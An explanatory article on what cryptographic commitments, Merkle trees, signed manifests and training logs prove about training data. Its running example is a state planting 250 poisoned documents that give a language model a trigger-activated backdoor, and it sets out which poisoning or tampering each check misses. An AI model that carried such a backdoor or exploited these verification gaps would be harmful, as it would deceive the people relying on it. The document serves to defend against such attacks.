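# What cryptographic commitments to training data prove, and why they do not show the data is harmless

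## Two questions about a training corpus

A training corpus is the collection of documents from which an AI model learns. The corpora for large language models contain billions of documents from many sources, far more than any team can read. A cryptographic commitment is a short value that someone computes from a dataset and publishes. It ties the publisher to that exact dataset, because anyone who later receives the data can repeat the computation and check whether the result matches. Researchers have proposed commitments, and protocols built on them, so that customers, regulators and rival governments can check what a developer claims about its training data.

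Suppose that three states, A, B and C, train a language model together. Each contributes about a third of a joint corpus of one billion documents and publishes a signed commitment to its share. A joint training team receives the shares, recomputes the three commitments, finds that they match the published ones and starts training. But state C put 250 harmful documents in its share before it computed its commitment. These documents teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain rare phrase appears in a prompt. Every check still passes, because C's commitment matches its share, its signature is valid, and the team trains only on documents that the states declared.

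Two questions about this corpus sound alike and have different answers:

- Is the data used the same as the data declared? Yes, down to the last bit.
- Is the declared data harmless? No, and none of the checks had any bearing on it.

From here on, "integrity" refers only to the first question. Data has integrity if it is identical to the data that its contributor committed to. Harmlessness means that training on the data does not give the model behaviour that the parties have agreed to exclude, so it depends on their agreement. For example, one state may want documents on software exploits in the corpus so that the model can help defend networks, while another may want none, and no computation on the files can determine which of them is right.

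A commitment proves that its maker had chosen an exact dataset by the time they published the commitment, and it lets others check whether data they receive later is that dataset. With additional techniques, a verifier can also gain evidence that a particular model was trained on that dataset. These checks give the same result for clean and poisoned data because they don't depend on what the documents contain or how they affect a model. Evidence that the data is harmless has to come from examining the data, testing the model, or having reasons to trust the contributor.

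### Why a joint project needs both answers

Suppose inspectors from A and B spend three months checking C's documents and clear them. If C never committed to its share, it can deliver a different version the next morning, and the inspection will have been wasted. The running example has the opposite problem, because the delivered data matches the commitment exactly but nobody has established what it contains. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which proposes cryptographic proofs of training, calls the verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

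A verifier can answer much of the first question without answering the second. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed log of every training step, with occasional replays of a step to catch forgeries. They report that training a two-billion-parameter model takes at most 1.19 times as long with the log as without it. They built the system for research papers, where an author may secretly train on the test questions, and it lets a verifier catch undeclared data. It would find nothing wrong with the three-state corpus, because C declared all 250 documents.

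A contributor to a joint corpus may also be an attacker, whereas ordinary data security assumes an owner protecting the data from outsiders. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that states building militarily significant AI may not trust one another's claims about it. A state in that position may also have a motive to plant something in a model that its rivals will use, and as a contributor it would not need to break in to do so. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe several arrangements in which the attacker is an ordinary participant. Some attackers send samples directly to the dataset's compiler. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on data that stays with them, each participant fully controls its own data and labels.

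C may also be innocent, since its agencies may have collected the 250 documents from web pages that somebody else had doctored. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large public datasets by spending $60 on expired domain names to which the dataset still pointed. The check on C's share passes whether C planted the documents or failed to notice them.

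Software engineers already make this distinction. *Source integrity threats*, part of the SLSA standard for protecting software on its way from author to user, puts the case of a producer who follows every procedure but submits bad code out of scope. It describes trust in the producer as "an important but separate property from integrity". Elsewhere, SLSA leaves users to find their own basis for that trust, such as open code with active users.

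### The tools and the attacks

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 digest of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the h changes one bit of the input, and the digest then begins 185f8db3. Two files can share a digest, since there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256, and commitment schemes depend on this difficulty.

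Any change to a file changes its digest, whether or not the change is harmful. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still had their old digest. Many of the other 1.8 million had presumably only been resized or re-encoded. So neither a match nor a mismatch shows whether an image is harmful.

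*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) compares a commitment to a locked vault. The sender puts something in and hands the vault over. The receiver cannot look inside without the sender's help (the commitment is hiding), and the sender can no longer swap the contents (it is binding). Formally, a commitment scheme has two procedures. Com(x, r) takes the data x and random bits r and returns a commitment c. Open(c, x, r) returns 1 if x and r fit c, and 0 otherwise. Binding means no feasible algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a different pair that opens the same c. Hiding means no feasible algorithm can distinguish a commitment to x from a commitment to 0.

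The random bits, or salt, matter whenever somebody could guess the data. Suppose C commits to a vote, yes or no, by publishing the plain digest of the word. A and B can hash both words and see which digest matches. If C adds 256 random bits before hashing and keeps them secret until the count, A and B can't check their guesses. Unsalted digests of single documents in a corpus likewise let an outsider who holds a document test whether it is in the corpus.

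A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. State A signs its commitment with a key that only A has, and the others check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, and A cannot plausibly disown one that does. A valid signature shows who made a statement but doesn't show that the statement is true. *Attestream* (2026) describes a system for delivering data in instalments to model developers. Both sides sign for each delivery, and the recipient also registers a digest that is supposed to stand for a model trained on the data. The paper concedes that the system verifies only that the recipient registered a digest, so a recipient who trained nothing can register junk.

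A manifest is a list of files with their digests and some declared facts about them. One line might give a file name, a digest, "100,000 documents", "French" and "public web pages, March 2026". *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for verifiable declarations about the parts of AI systems, notes that SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats for listing software components, already support checks of this kind on files. When the issuer signs the list, it becomes a signed manifest. Anyone with the file can recompute the digest or count the documents, but a reader may have only the issuer's word for the collection date or for a remark such as "screened for malicious content".

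The prover makes a claim about data or training, and the verifier checks it. For Choi and colleagues, the prover is the developer who trained the model, and the verifier might be a regulator. The same party can be the prover for one claim and the verifier for another. When C delivers its share, C is the prover and the training team is the verifier. When the team reports that it trained on the three shares and nothing else, the team is the prover and the states are the verifiers.

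Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data so that the model learns something its developers did not want. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) describes an attack on a small neural network that learns to tell vehicles apart by their sound from about 9,600 recordings. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. The network then mistook 95.7% of the trucks in the test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%, the same as without the attack. This is less surprising given that those 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data. Cars also make up 84% of the whole set, so a network that always answered "car" would score about 84%.

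A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Adi and colleagues define it for models that sort inputs into classes. Their definition uses a set T of trigger inputs, each assigned a wrong label. The model has the backdoor if, for some small ε, it errs with probability at most ε on ordinary inputs and gives the assigned wrong label with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from T. The first condition makes backdoors hard to find, because ordinary tests consist of ordinary inputs.

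State C's 250 documents have a precedent in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). With 250 of these in the training data, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with only 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment on a model that had already been through its main training, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused.

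This does not fully apply to the three states. The largest run used 260 billion tokens, and a billion documents as long as the poisoned ones would contain more than six times as many. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the main training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. So 250 poisoned documents is a reasonable number for the example, but it could be too low.

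### Before or after the commitment

Source poisoning means adding harmful data to a contribution before the contributor commits to it. Post-commitment tampering means changing the data afterwards. State C's case is source poisoning. If a technician on the training team added 250 documents to B's share after B published its commitment, that would be post-commitment tampering, and the next comparison with the commitment would expose it.

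Carlini and colleagues devised an attack on each side of this distinction. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. A developer who downloads a picture a year after the list was compiled may get a different one from the one the compilers saw, because someone has since bought the domain. Compilers can defend against this "split-view" poisoning by including a digest of each picture in the list, so that the downloader can discard any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this defense.

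Their other attack uses Wikipedia, which publishes a full copy of its English edition twice a month. Volunteers revert much of the vandalism within minutes, but the copying procedure visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before an article is copied. The copy keeps the edit permanently, though volunteers may soon remove it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of the articles, ignoring practical obstacles such as bans and limits on the rate of editing. Digests don't help here, because a digest of that copy is a digest of the poisoned text. The proposed defences are to visit the articles in random order over a longer period, or to delay publishing the copy until trusted editors have had time to correct it. Both require somebody to notice that an edit is bad. Even for the image lists,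 digests help only if the maintainer is honest and takes them "prior to any attack".

Whether a commitment detects the 48 relabelled recordings depends on when the labels were changed. Dahme proposes combining the digests of all recordings and their labels into a Merkle root, a single digest for the whole dataset, and stopping training if the root does not match. This detects edits made to the label file after the root is computed. But Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, which would write the false labels before the root was computed. The root would then cover the false labels, so it would match and training would go ahead.

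## Making and checking a dataset commitment

Dahme's single digest for a whole dataset protects the data only if the people who build and check the digest follow the same procedure. A contributor decides which bytes make up a record, hashes the records into a tree, signs a manifest containing the tree's root, and enters the manifest in a log. A mistake at any step can let somebody change the data later without failing a check, and the commitment then fails to protect integrity, which is its only purpose.

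### From documents to bytes

A hash function works on bytes, and the same document can be stored as different byte strings. Unicode, the standard encoding for text, can represent é as one character or as an e followed by a combining accent. A record in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can list its fields in any order. If state B hashes one version and the training team receives another, the digests will differ even though the content is the same.

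B and the team therefore need a canonical form, meaning written rules that turn each record into exactly one string of bytes. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* for the model parameters in their ledger of training runs. They write the parameters as JSON with the fields in a fixed order and round each weight to eight decimal places, because floating-point arithmetic does not always give the same final digits.

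A commitment does not protect anything that the canonical form removes. Two sets of weights that differ only in the twelfth decimal place get the same digest, which is probably harmless, but ignoring differences in text can do harm. Suppose the rules delete invisible characters before hashing, but the training program reads the original files. Somebody could then insert a trigger made of invisible characters after the commitment, and every digest would still match. The team can avoid this by training on the canonical bytes, so that nothing the rules delete reaches the model.

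Merely re-encoding an image changes its digest. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes because it gives similar-looking images the same or a similar value. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that people can adjust the pixels of two different images until their hashes match, and that a manipulated image may look identical to the original. Poisoned images often differ from clean ones by changes too small to see, which a perceptual hash is designed to ignore. Perceptual hashes therefore help to find near-copies but can't serve as commitments.

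Each record should include everything the training program uses, such as the label and any metadata that affects how often a document appears. If Dahme's tree had covered only the sound recordings, anyone could have relabelled the trucks after the commitment. The record should also show where each field ends. A program that just joins text and label produces the same bytes for the text "route 1" with label "23" as for the text "route 12" with label "3". Writing the length of each field in front of it removes the ambiguity.

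A more serious mistake is to hash an identifier for the content instead of the content. Xu and colleagues first define a tree over documents, but their ledger then computes the dataset's root from a list of document IDs, and the auditor recomputes it from the same IDs. Unless each ID is a digest of its document, somebody could replace every document, keep the IDs, and the root would still match. Hashing a list of web addresses has the same weakness, which the split-view attack exploits. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which presents an image dataset, recommends identifiers computed from the files themselves.

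B also has to choose how much data goes into one record. Suppose the billion documents of the joint corpus sit in 10,000 files of 100,000 documents each. Hashing whole files gives only 10,000 digests, but a verifier who wants to check one document then needs the other 99,999 in its file. Hashing each document separately lets B open a single document to an inspector. This produces a billion 32-byte digests, or 32 gigabytes, which is small next to a corpus of several terabytes.

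### Salting the records

If the data is secret, B adds a random salt to each record before hashing it. B needs the salts even if it never publishes the records' digests, because a proof about one record normally contains the digest of its neighbour. Suppose B opens record 5 to an inspector from A, and record 4 is a medical form whose contents the inspector can guess except for a four-digit diagnosis code. Without a salt, the inspector can hash the form with each of the 10,000 possible codes and find the one that matches record 4's digest in well under a second, just as A and B could have guessed C's vote.

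Xu and colleagues hash the documents without a salt, though they add one to the model parameters. Their tree therefore hides only documents that nobody can guess, although they introduce it as a way to commit to a dataset "without revealing individual documents".

Every record needs its own salt. If B used one salt for the whole dataset, it would have to reveal that salt the first time it opened a record, and an inspector could then test guesses about every other record. Storing a billion 32-byte salts takes an extra 32 gigabytes. B can instead store one secret key and derive each salt from the key and the record's number, but if it loses the key, it can no longer open any record.

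Salting also prevents the other parties from making some useful checks. With unsalted digests, A and B could compare lists to find documents they had both contributed, or hash a document known to be malicious and look for it in C's list. One compromise is to give the salts to the training team, which receives the documents anyway, and withhold them from everyone else.

### Building the tree

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact definition of a Merkle tree. Their specification, also called RFC 9162, describes public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, but the same tree works for training records. It uses two formulas, in which H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes:

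- The digest of a record d, called a leaf, is H(0x00 ‖ d).
- The digest of a pair, called an internal node, is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right).

For a list of n records, the builder takes the largest power of two smaller than n, makes one tree from that many records and another from the rest, and hashes the two roots as a pair. With eight records the two halves are equal:

```
                     R
              /             \
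       h0123                   h4567
     /       \               /       \
  h01         h23         h45         h67
 /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
h0    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7
|     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
d0    d1    d2    d3    d4    d5    d6    d7
```

Here d0 to d7 are the records in canonical form, each with its salt in front, and R is the Merkle root. Changing one letter of d5 changes h5, h45, h4567 and R.

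The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off an internal node as a record. If B left them out, h0123 would be the digest of h01 and h23 joined together, and also the digest of a "document" consisting of those 64 bytes. A dataset of two such documents, h01 ‖ h23 and h45 ‖ h67, would then have the same root as the eight real ones. The fake documents look like random bytes and would hardly pass as French web pages, but someone could use them to misstate how many records the root covers. The tree that Xu and colleagues describe has this flaw.

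Their tree also copies the last node whenever a level has an odd number of nodes, so a list of three records has the same root as a list of four that repeats the third record at the end. In a large tree the copying happens at several levels, which multiplies the number of possible duplicates. With exactly one billion records, each of the last 512 could appear 512 times in the training data without changing the root. If C's 250 documents were among those 512, the corpus could contain 128,000 poisoned documents and still match the root. The tree in RFC 9162 avoids this by never copying a node. Signing the number of records together with the root also exposes the extra copies.

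The choice of hash function matters most when the contributor may be dishonest. Researchers have published pairs of different files that share an MD5 digest, and others that share a SHA-1 digest. An outsider who wants to replace one of B's files must match an existing digest, which nobody can do in practice even for MD5. State C has an easier task because it writes both files. It can prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same digest, show the first to the inspectors and deliver the second. MD5 may therefore be adequate for catching damaged downloads, but not for a commitment by a party that the others do not trust.

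A hash function that is safe today may fail later. According to Laurie and colleagues, a log cannot change its hash function partway through its life, so the operator has to freeze the log and start a new one. Contributors likewise have to compute a new root, and they need the original records to do it. They should do this while the old function is still sound, because afterwards the old root no longer proves which records they started from.

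### Checking one record

Suppose the inspector wants to confirm that record 5 lies under B's root. B sends the record with its salt, its position and an inclusion proof consisting of three digests: h4, h67 and h0123. The inspector already has R and the number of records from B's signed manifest, and computes:

1. h5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5)
2. h45 = H(0x01 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)
3. h4567 = H(0x01 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)
4. R′ = H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567)

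If R′ equals R, the record is in the tree at position 5. To make a different record pass this check, B would have to find two inputs with the same digest. In this tree, the position also determines the order in which to join the digests. In binary, 5 is 101, and each digit, starting from the right, gives the order for one step. A 1 means the digest from the proof goes on the left, and a 0 means it goes on the right.

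Doubling the number of records adds only one digest to the proof. One billion is a little less than 2³⁰, so a proof for a corpus of one billion records needs at most 30 digests of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. Most records need all 30, but the last few hundred need only 21 because the tree is not quite full. The inspector computes at most 31 hashes, regardless of the record's length.

The training team doesn't need inclusion proofs when it receives B's entire share, because it can recompute the root from all the records. The proofs are for parties who see only a few documents. They show that a record is present, but an ordinary Merkle tree has no comparably short proof that a record is absent. Showing that anyone trained on the record requires other methods.

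If A and B want to inspect a random sample of C's records, C must publish its root before they choose the positions. Otherwise C could wait for their choice and build a tree with clean documents in those positions. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced training, the training provider likewise commits to its evidence before anyone reveals the random numbers that select which parts to audit.

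### Signing the manifest

A root is only 32 bytes and has no meaning without a description. B's manifest should contain at least the following:

- the name and version of the dataset, and the version it replaces
- the Merkle root and the number of records
- the hash function and the version of the rules for the canonical form
- every file that belongs to the dataset, with its digest
- the facts B declares about the data, such as languages and collection dates

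Software for signing manifests already exists, although its makers built it mainly for finished models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format allows annotations and puts one signature over the whole list of files, which can include datasets. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) produces such signatures. It can hash whole files or pieces of files, but it does not build a tree of individual documents. B would have to compute the tree's root with another program, write it into a small file with the other fields, and sign that file along with the data.

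Practice is less settled for datasets than for models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and says the same methods should work for datasets. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes dataset signing as a planned extension. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a standards group known for labelling the origin of photographs, recommends one signed hash for a single-file dataset and a top-level manifest listing all the files for a larger one.

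To check a signed manifest, the verifier checks the signature, then recomputes the digest of each file on disk and compares it with the one in the manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI counts the check as passed only if every digest matches. But a verifier that checks only the files in the manifest can miss a file that is not in it. Sigstore's program skips files belonging to the version-control system Git by default, and IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models tell users to skip two such paths. Sigstore's *Releases* describe a newer option that ignores any file absent from the manifest.

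These exceptions are reasonable for a model whose software loads only the files it expects. A training program may instead read every file in a folder. Somebody could then add a new file containing 250 documents after B has signed, and the check would still pass with the newer option on. The team can prevent this by letting the training program read only listed files and by treating any other file in the folder as a failure. It should also test the verifier occasionally with an altered file, because an early version of Sigstore's program had a bug that made it report success even after verification had failed.

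A valid signature identifies a key, but the verifier also has to know who owns it. If the training team accepts any valid signature, an attacker can alter B's manifest and re-sign it with their own key. IBM's instructions therefore include the expected signer's email address. Anyone who steals B's key can also sign as B. Sigstore reduces this danger with certificates that expire soon after the signer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Rival states may not want an American company to verify their officials' identities. They could instead use their own certificates or a privately run copy of Sigstore, both of which the OpenSSF format accepts.

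The Coalition for Secure AI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with files between their creation and the first signature. For B, the agency collecting the documents could sign each file the day it is finished, and B's ministry could sign the complete manifest later. If someone in the ministry altered a file in between, the agency's signature would no longer match that file.

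### Entering the manifest in a log

Nothing so far stops C from signing two manifests. It could send one root to A, whose inspectors then examine the matching data, and send a different root and dataset to the training team. Both signatures would be valid, and each dataset would match its root. A and the training team would discover the difference only if they compared what they had received.

A transparency log is a public list of entries that its operator can only add to. RFC 9162 describes logs for website certificates, but Laurie and colleagues note that the method works for any kind of data. For the joint project, the entries would be manifests. The log keeps them in its own Merkle tree, separate from the trees of documents, and the operator regularly signs a "tree head" containing the current root, the number of entries and the time. If A and the team accept only manifests that come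 with an inclusion proof for the log, C has to enter both of its manifests in the log, where the others can see them.

The operator must also show, with a consistency proof, that it has not changed old entries. Suppose the tree drawn above is the log, and A saved its root, h0123, when it had only four entries. The log now has eight entries and the root R. The operator sends A the single digest h4567, and A computes H(0x01 ‖ h0123 ‖ h4567). If the result is R, the first four entries have not changed. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 digests.

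The operator could still keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show one to A and the other to the team. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Users can catch a dishonest operator by comparing the tree heads they have received, a practice called gossip, but the specification does not say how. This is hard on the web because there are billions of users, but three states can send each other the latest tree head through a channel that the operator does not control. Two signed heads for the same number of entries but with different roots would prove that the operator cheated.

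They could also require several signatures on every tree head. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, combines the issuer's signature with signatures from other parties who check that the log works correctly and may keep copies of it. In the joint project, the team might accept a tree head only after A, B and C have all signed it.

A log also gives better evidence of when a manifest existed than a date the contributor wrote in it. When a log accepts an entry, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period. A cautious user asks for the inclusion proof once that period has passed. The timestamp shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, if the operator's clock was right. It doesn't show when anyone collected the documents.

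The log is useful only if somebody reads it. If a thief signs a manifest with A's key and enters it in the log, the entry is public, but the log's software cannot detect that A did not make it. Sigstore therefore advises signers to monitor the log for signatures in their name. Readers can also see the file names and declared facts in every manifest. A state that considers these sensitive can instead enter a salted digest of its manifest and send the manifest only to its partners.

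### What each element establishes

In the table, each element also depends on correct software and on the parties' agreement about the canonical form.

| Element | What it establishes | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | A file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | Nobody can find two inputs with the same digest |
| Merkle root | A whole list of records is identical to the committed list, in the same order | A sound hash function, and different formulas for leaves and internal nodes |
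| Inclusion proof | One particular record lies under the root | The same as for the root, and the verifier has the genuine root |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the manifest | Nobody has stolen the key, and the verifier knows whose it is |
| Timestamp | The manifest existed by a certain time | The issuer of the timestamp is honest and has a correct clock |
| Log | The manifests entered the log in a certain order, and everyone sees the same list | The parties compare tree heads, and somebody reads the entries |

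## Linking committed data to the trained model

Suppose the training team has received all three shares, recomputed every digest and found each manifest in the log, so it has the right files. It later publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nothing in the log connects these weights to the files. The team could have trained on half of the files, or on all of them plus a folder of its own, and the three roots would be the same. Nobody can recover a list of the training documents from the weights either.

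This matters even if the team is honest. Before training, a team normally removes duplicates, splits the text into tokens and decides to repeat some sources more often than others. A bug in any of these steps could drop a third of B's share without changing any file. To link the roots to the weights, a verifier therefore has to follow the data from the committed records into the batches, the groups of examples that the model processes between weight updates.

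Repeating the whole training run would come close to showing that the committed data produced the model. But Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Even an honest repetition would not produce exactly the same weights, because processors differ slightly in how they round numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that requires less computation.

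### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues gave the problem its name. A proof of training data is a protocol that convinces a verifier that given model weights resulted from training on a given dataset. In their definition, an honest prover trains on a dataset D* with settings M* and obtains weights W* and a witness J*, which is a record of the run. A valid protocol meets two conditions:

- The verifier accepts the true D*, M*, J* and W* with a probability of at least 1 − δ₁.
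- If a prover with any feasible amount of computing power claims a different dataset D for the same weights, the verifier rejects the claim with a probability of at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests but don't claim to have a protocol that provably meets this definition. They also concede that any verifier using much less compute than the training run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few documents.

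The prover gives the verifier a series of checkpoints as evidence of how the model was trained. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that developers save during training anyway. The prover also provides the data, the code and the settings, which together with the checkpoints make up the training transcript. The verifier then tests the transcript for signs that the prover has forged it.

The approach grew out of proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The verifier asks the person claiming ownership for a transcript of the training run and repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. Proof of learning only has to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original run, presumably because a thief who uses as much could have trained a model honestly. A developer with data to hide may be willing to use far more,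 so a proof of training data has to stop forgeries made with that much computing power too.

#### Fixing the start and the order

A transcript is easy to forge if the prover can choose where training starts. It could claim, for instance, that the "random" initial weights happened to be the final ones, which would leave the verifier no training to check. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing a seed from the data itself:

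s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public generator of random-looking numbers turns the seed s into the initial weights, and another turns it into the required order of the training examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, and therefore the initial weights and the whole order. To falsely claim that it used a different dataset, a prover would need one whose required order happens to fit the checkpoints it already has. Choi and colleagues argue that nobody can find such a dataset efficiently, but they treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

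A verifier can recompute the seed from the digests without seeing the examples. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for this. The joint project's team could derive its seed from the three roots in the log, and anyone who reads the log could then work out which initial weights and which order of the billion documents the team was supposed to use.

The method only works if all the data exists before training starts. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash those attempts in advance.

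#### Testing for recent memorization

The verifier still has to find out whether the team followed the prescribed order. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. The standard measure of prediction error is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

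M(d, W) = (average loss of W on held-out documents) − (loss of W on d)

The prover leaves the last documents in the prescribed order out of training as the held-out set. The verifier then looks at how much M rises from one checkpoint to the next.

Suppose the team says it used a certain document between checkpoints 6 and 7. At checkpoint 6, the loss is 3.2 on both the held-out documents and this one, so M is 0. At checkpoint 7, the loss is 3.1 on the held-out documents and 2.9 on this one, so M is 0.2. The rise suggests the team used the document between those checkpoints. One document proves little because losses vary, but an average over thousands of documents shows a clear pattern. In honest runs, average memorization of a segment (the data between two checkpoints) was highest at the checkpoint immediately after it, then declined as the model partly forgot the text.

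The verifier can use the same measurements to estimate how much declared data the prover skipped. It computes the rise in M for every held-out document and finds the 10th percentile. If the model trained on a whole segment, far fewer than 10% of the segment's documents should fall below that value. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them fall below it. Dividing the percentage of the segment's documents below the value by 10% therefore gives an upper estimate of the skipped share. For example, if 1% of the documents fall below the value, the prover skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

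#### Retraining selected segments

None of this helps against data that the prover used but did not declare, since the verifier has no copy to measure the loss on. For that, the verifier has to retrain. It loads checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, repeats the declared training for segment i on its own hardware and obtains weights Ŵᵢ. It then computes the distance between Ŵᵢ and the reported Wᵢ, divided by the average distance that the two runs moved from Wᵢ₋₁:

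‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε

The verifier sets the tolerance ε large enough to allow for rounding differences between honest runs. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can do it only for a few segments, some chosen at random and others because their results on less compute-intensive tests looked suspicious.

### What the GPT-2 experiment caught

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They then simulated several kinds of false transcript. In one, which joined two unrelated runs, the weights jumped suddenly and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. Another contained invented checkpoints, which lacked the usual pattern of memorization. The estimate of skipped data also distinguished honest segments from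 ones in which the prover had left out as little as 5% of the data.

If the verifier measures the loss on only 1% of the data, the new tests use 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. That figure excludes retraining, which is the part that responds to undeclared data. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from GitHub, a site for program code. The memorization test showed no difference, but retraining did, as did a plot of how far the weights had moved in each segment.

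The smaller of these additions came to roughly 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents in the largest run by Souly and colleagues contained only about 420,000, or a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues state that their method does not address small additions of data, so it cannot detect inserted backdoors, and that it also does not cover small direct changes to the weights. The tests can therefore support a claim that the team trained on roughly the declared corpus, but they can't show that it used nothing else.

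The verifier also needs the complete data, weights and code, as well as hardware that can reproduce a segment of the training run. Three states with secrets to protect may find this access harder to accept than the cost. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, so that the prover would disclose only hashes outside it.

### Logging every update

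Liu and Sharma try to close the gap for undeclared data by recording every update of the weights, where Choi and colleagues had one checkpoint per thousand updates. A small program runs alongside the training software and does the following for each update:

1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a fingerprint of the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps between updates) and hashes of the batch.
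2. The trainer computes the update, and the program records fingerprints of the result.
3. The program hashes these records to decide, in effect at random, whether to check the update. In the experiments it checked 1% of them.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats the computation from the old weights and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

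The trainer must commit to the result in step 2 before learning in step 3 whether it will be checked. This is the same precaution as publishing a root before anyone chooses which records to inspect. Linking each record to the previous one prevents the trainer from later removing an update it would rather hide.

Copying billions of weights out of the processor and hashing them at every update would take too long. The program therefore multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with few columns and hashes the smaller product. The verifier can later do the same to the published model and look for the resulting hash in the log. The program also stores a hash of every fixed-length sequence of consecutive tokens, so the verifier can search the log for a particular text. In the joint project, a verifier who holds the corpus could use these hashes to find any logged sequence that does not occur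 in the three shares. Even if the trainer keeps that data private, the verifier learns that the run used something undeclared.

Liu and Sharma also limit the size of the code that computes the updates. Without a limit, the trainer could store an entire dataset in the code and train the model on it without including it in any batch.

In tests that spread undeclared, missing or swapped data over the whole training run, the system caught nearly every case involving amounts that earlier research found large enough to poison a model. If 1% of updates are checked, and every check of a wrong update exposes it, 500 wrong updates all escape detection with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, while 100 escape with a probability of 37%. A project can check more often to catch smaller changes. At a rate of 10%, 50 wrong updates all escape only about 0.5% of the time.

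The assumption in that calculation is not fully proven. Liu and Sharma prove a worst-case bound, but it is much weaker because it allows for changes that the fingerprint of the weights does not detect. The evidence that such changes don't matter in practice is experimental. In one experiment, they optimized a model against the fingerprint and could not change its behaviour substantially without triggering the check or damaging the model.

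In Liu and Sharma's test of a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors, running time rose to at most 1.19 times normal and memory use to at most 1.11 times. They measured both over 100 million tokens, a small part of a normal training run for a model of that size. Other runs used models as small as 100 million parameters.

The weakest point for the three states is the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. The proofs assume that it runs in a system that cryptographically proves each of its steps. To save time, the working version relies on obfuscated code instead. Liu and Sharma call it an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot alter, copy or imitate the program. This may be reasonable for researchers, but an intelligence agency would have more skill and more reason to reverse-engineer the program.

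### Replaying against published commitments

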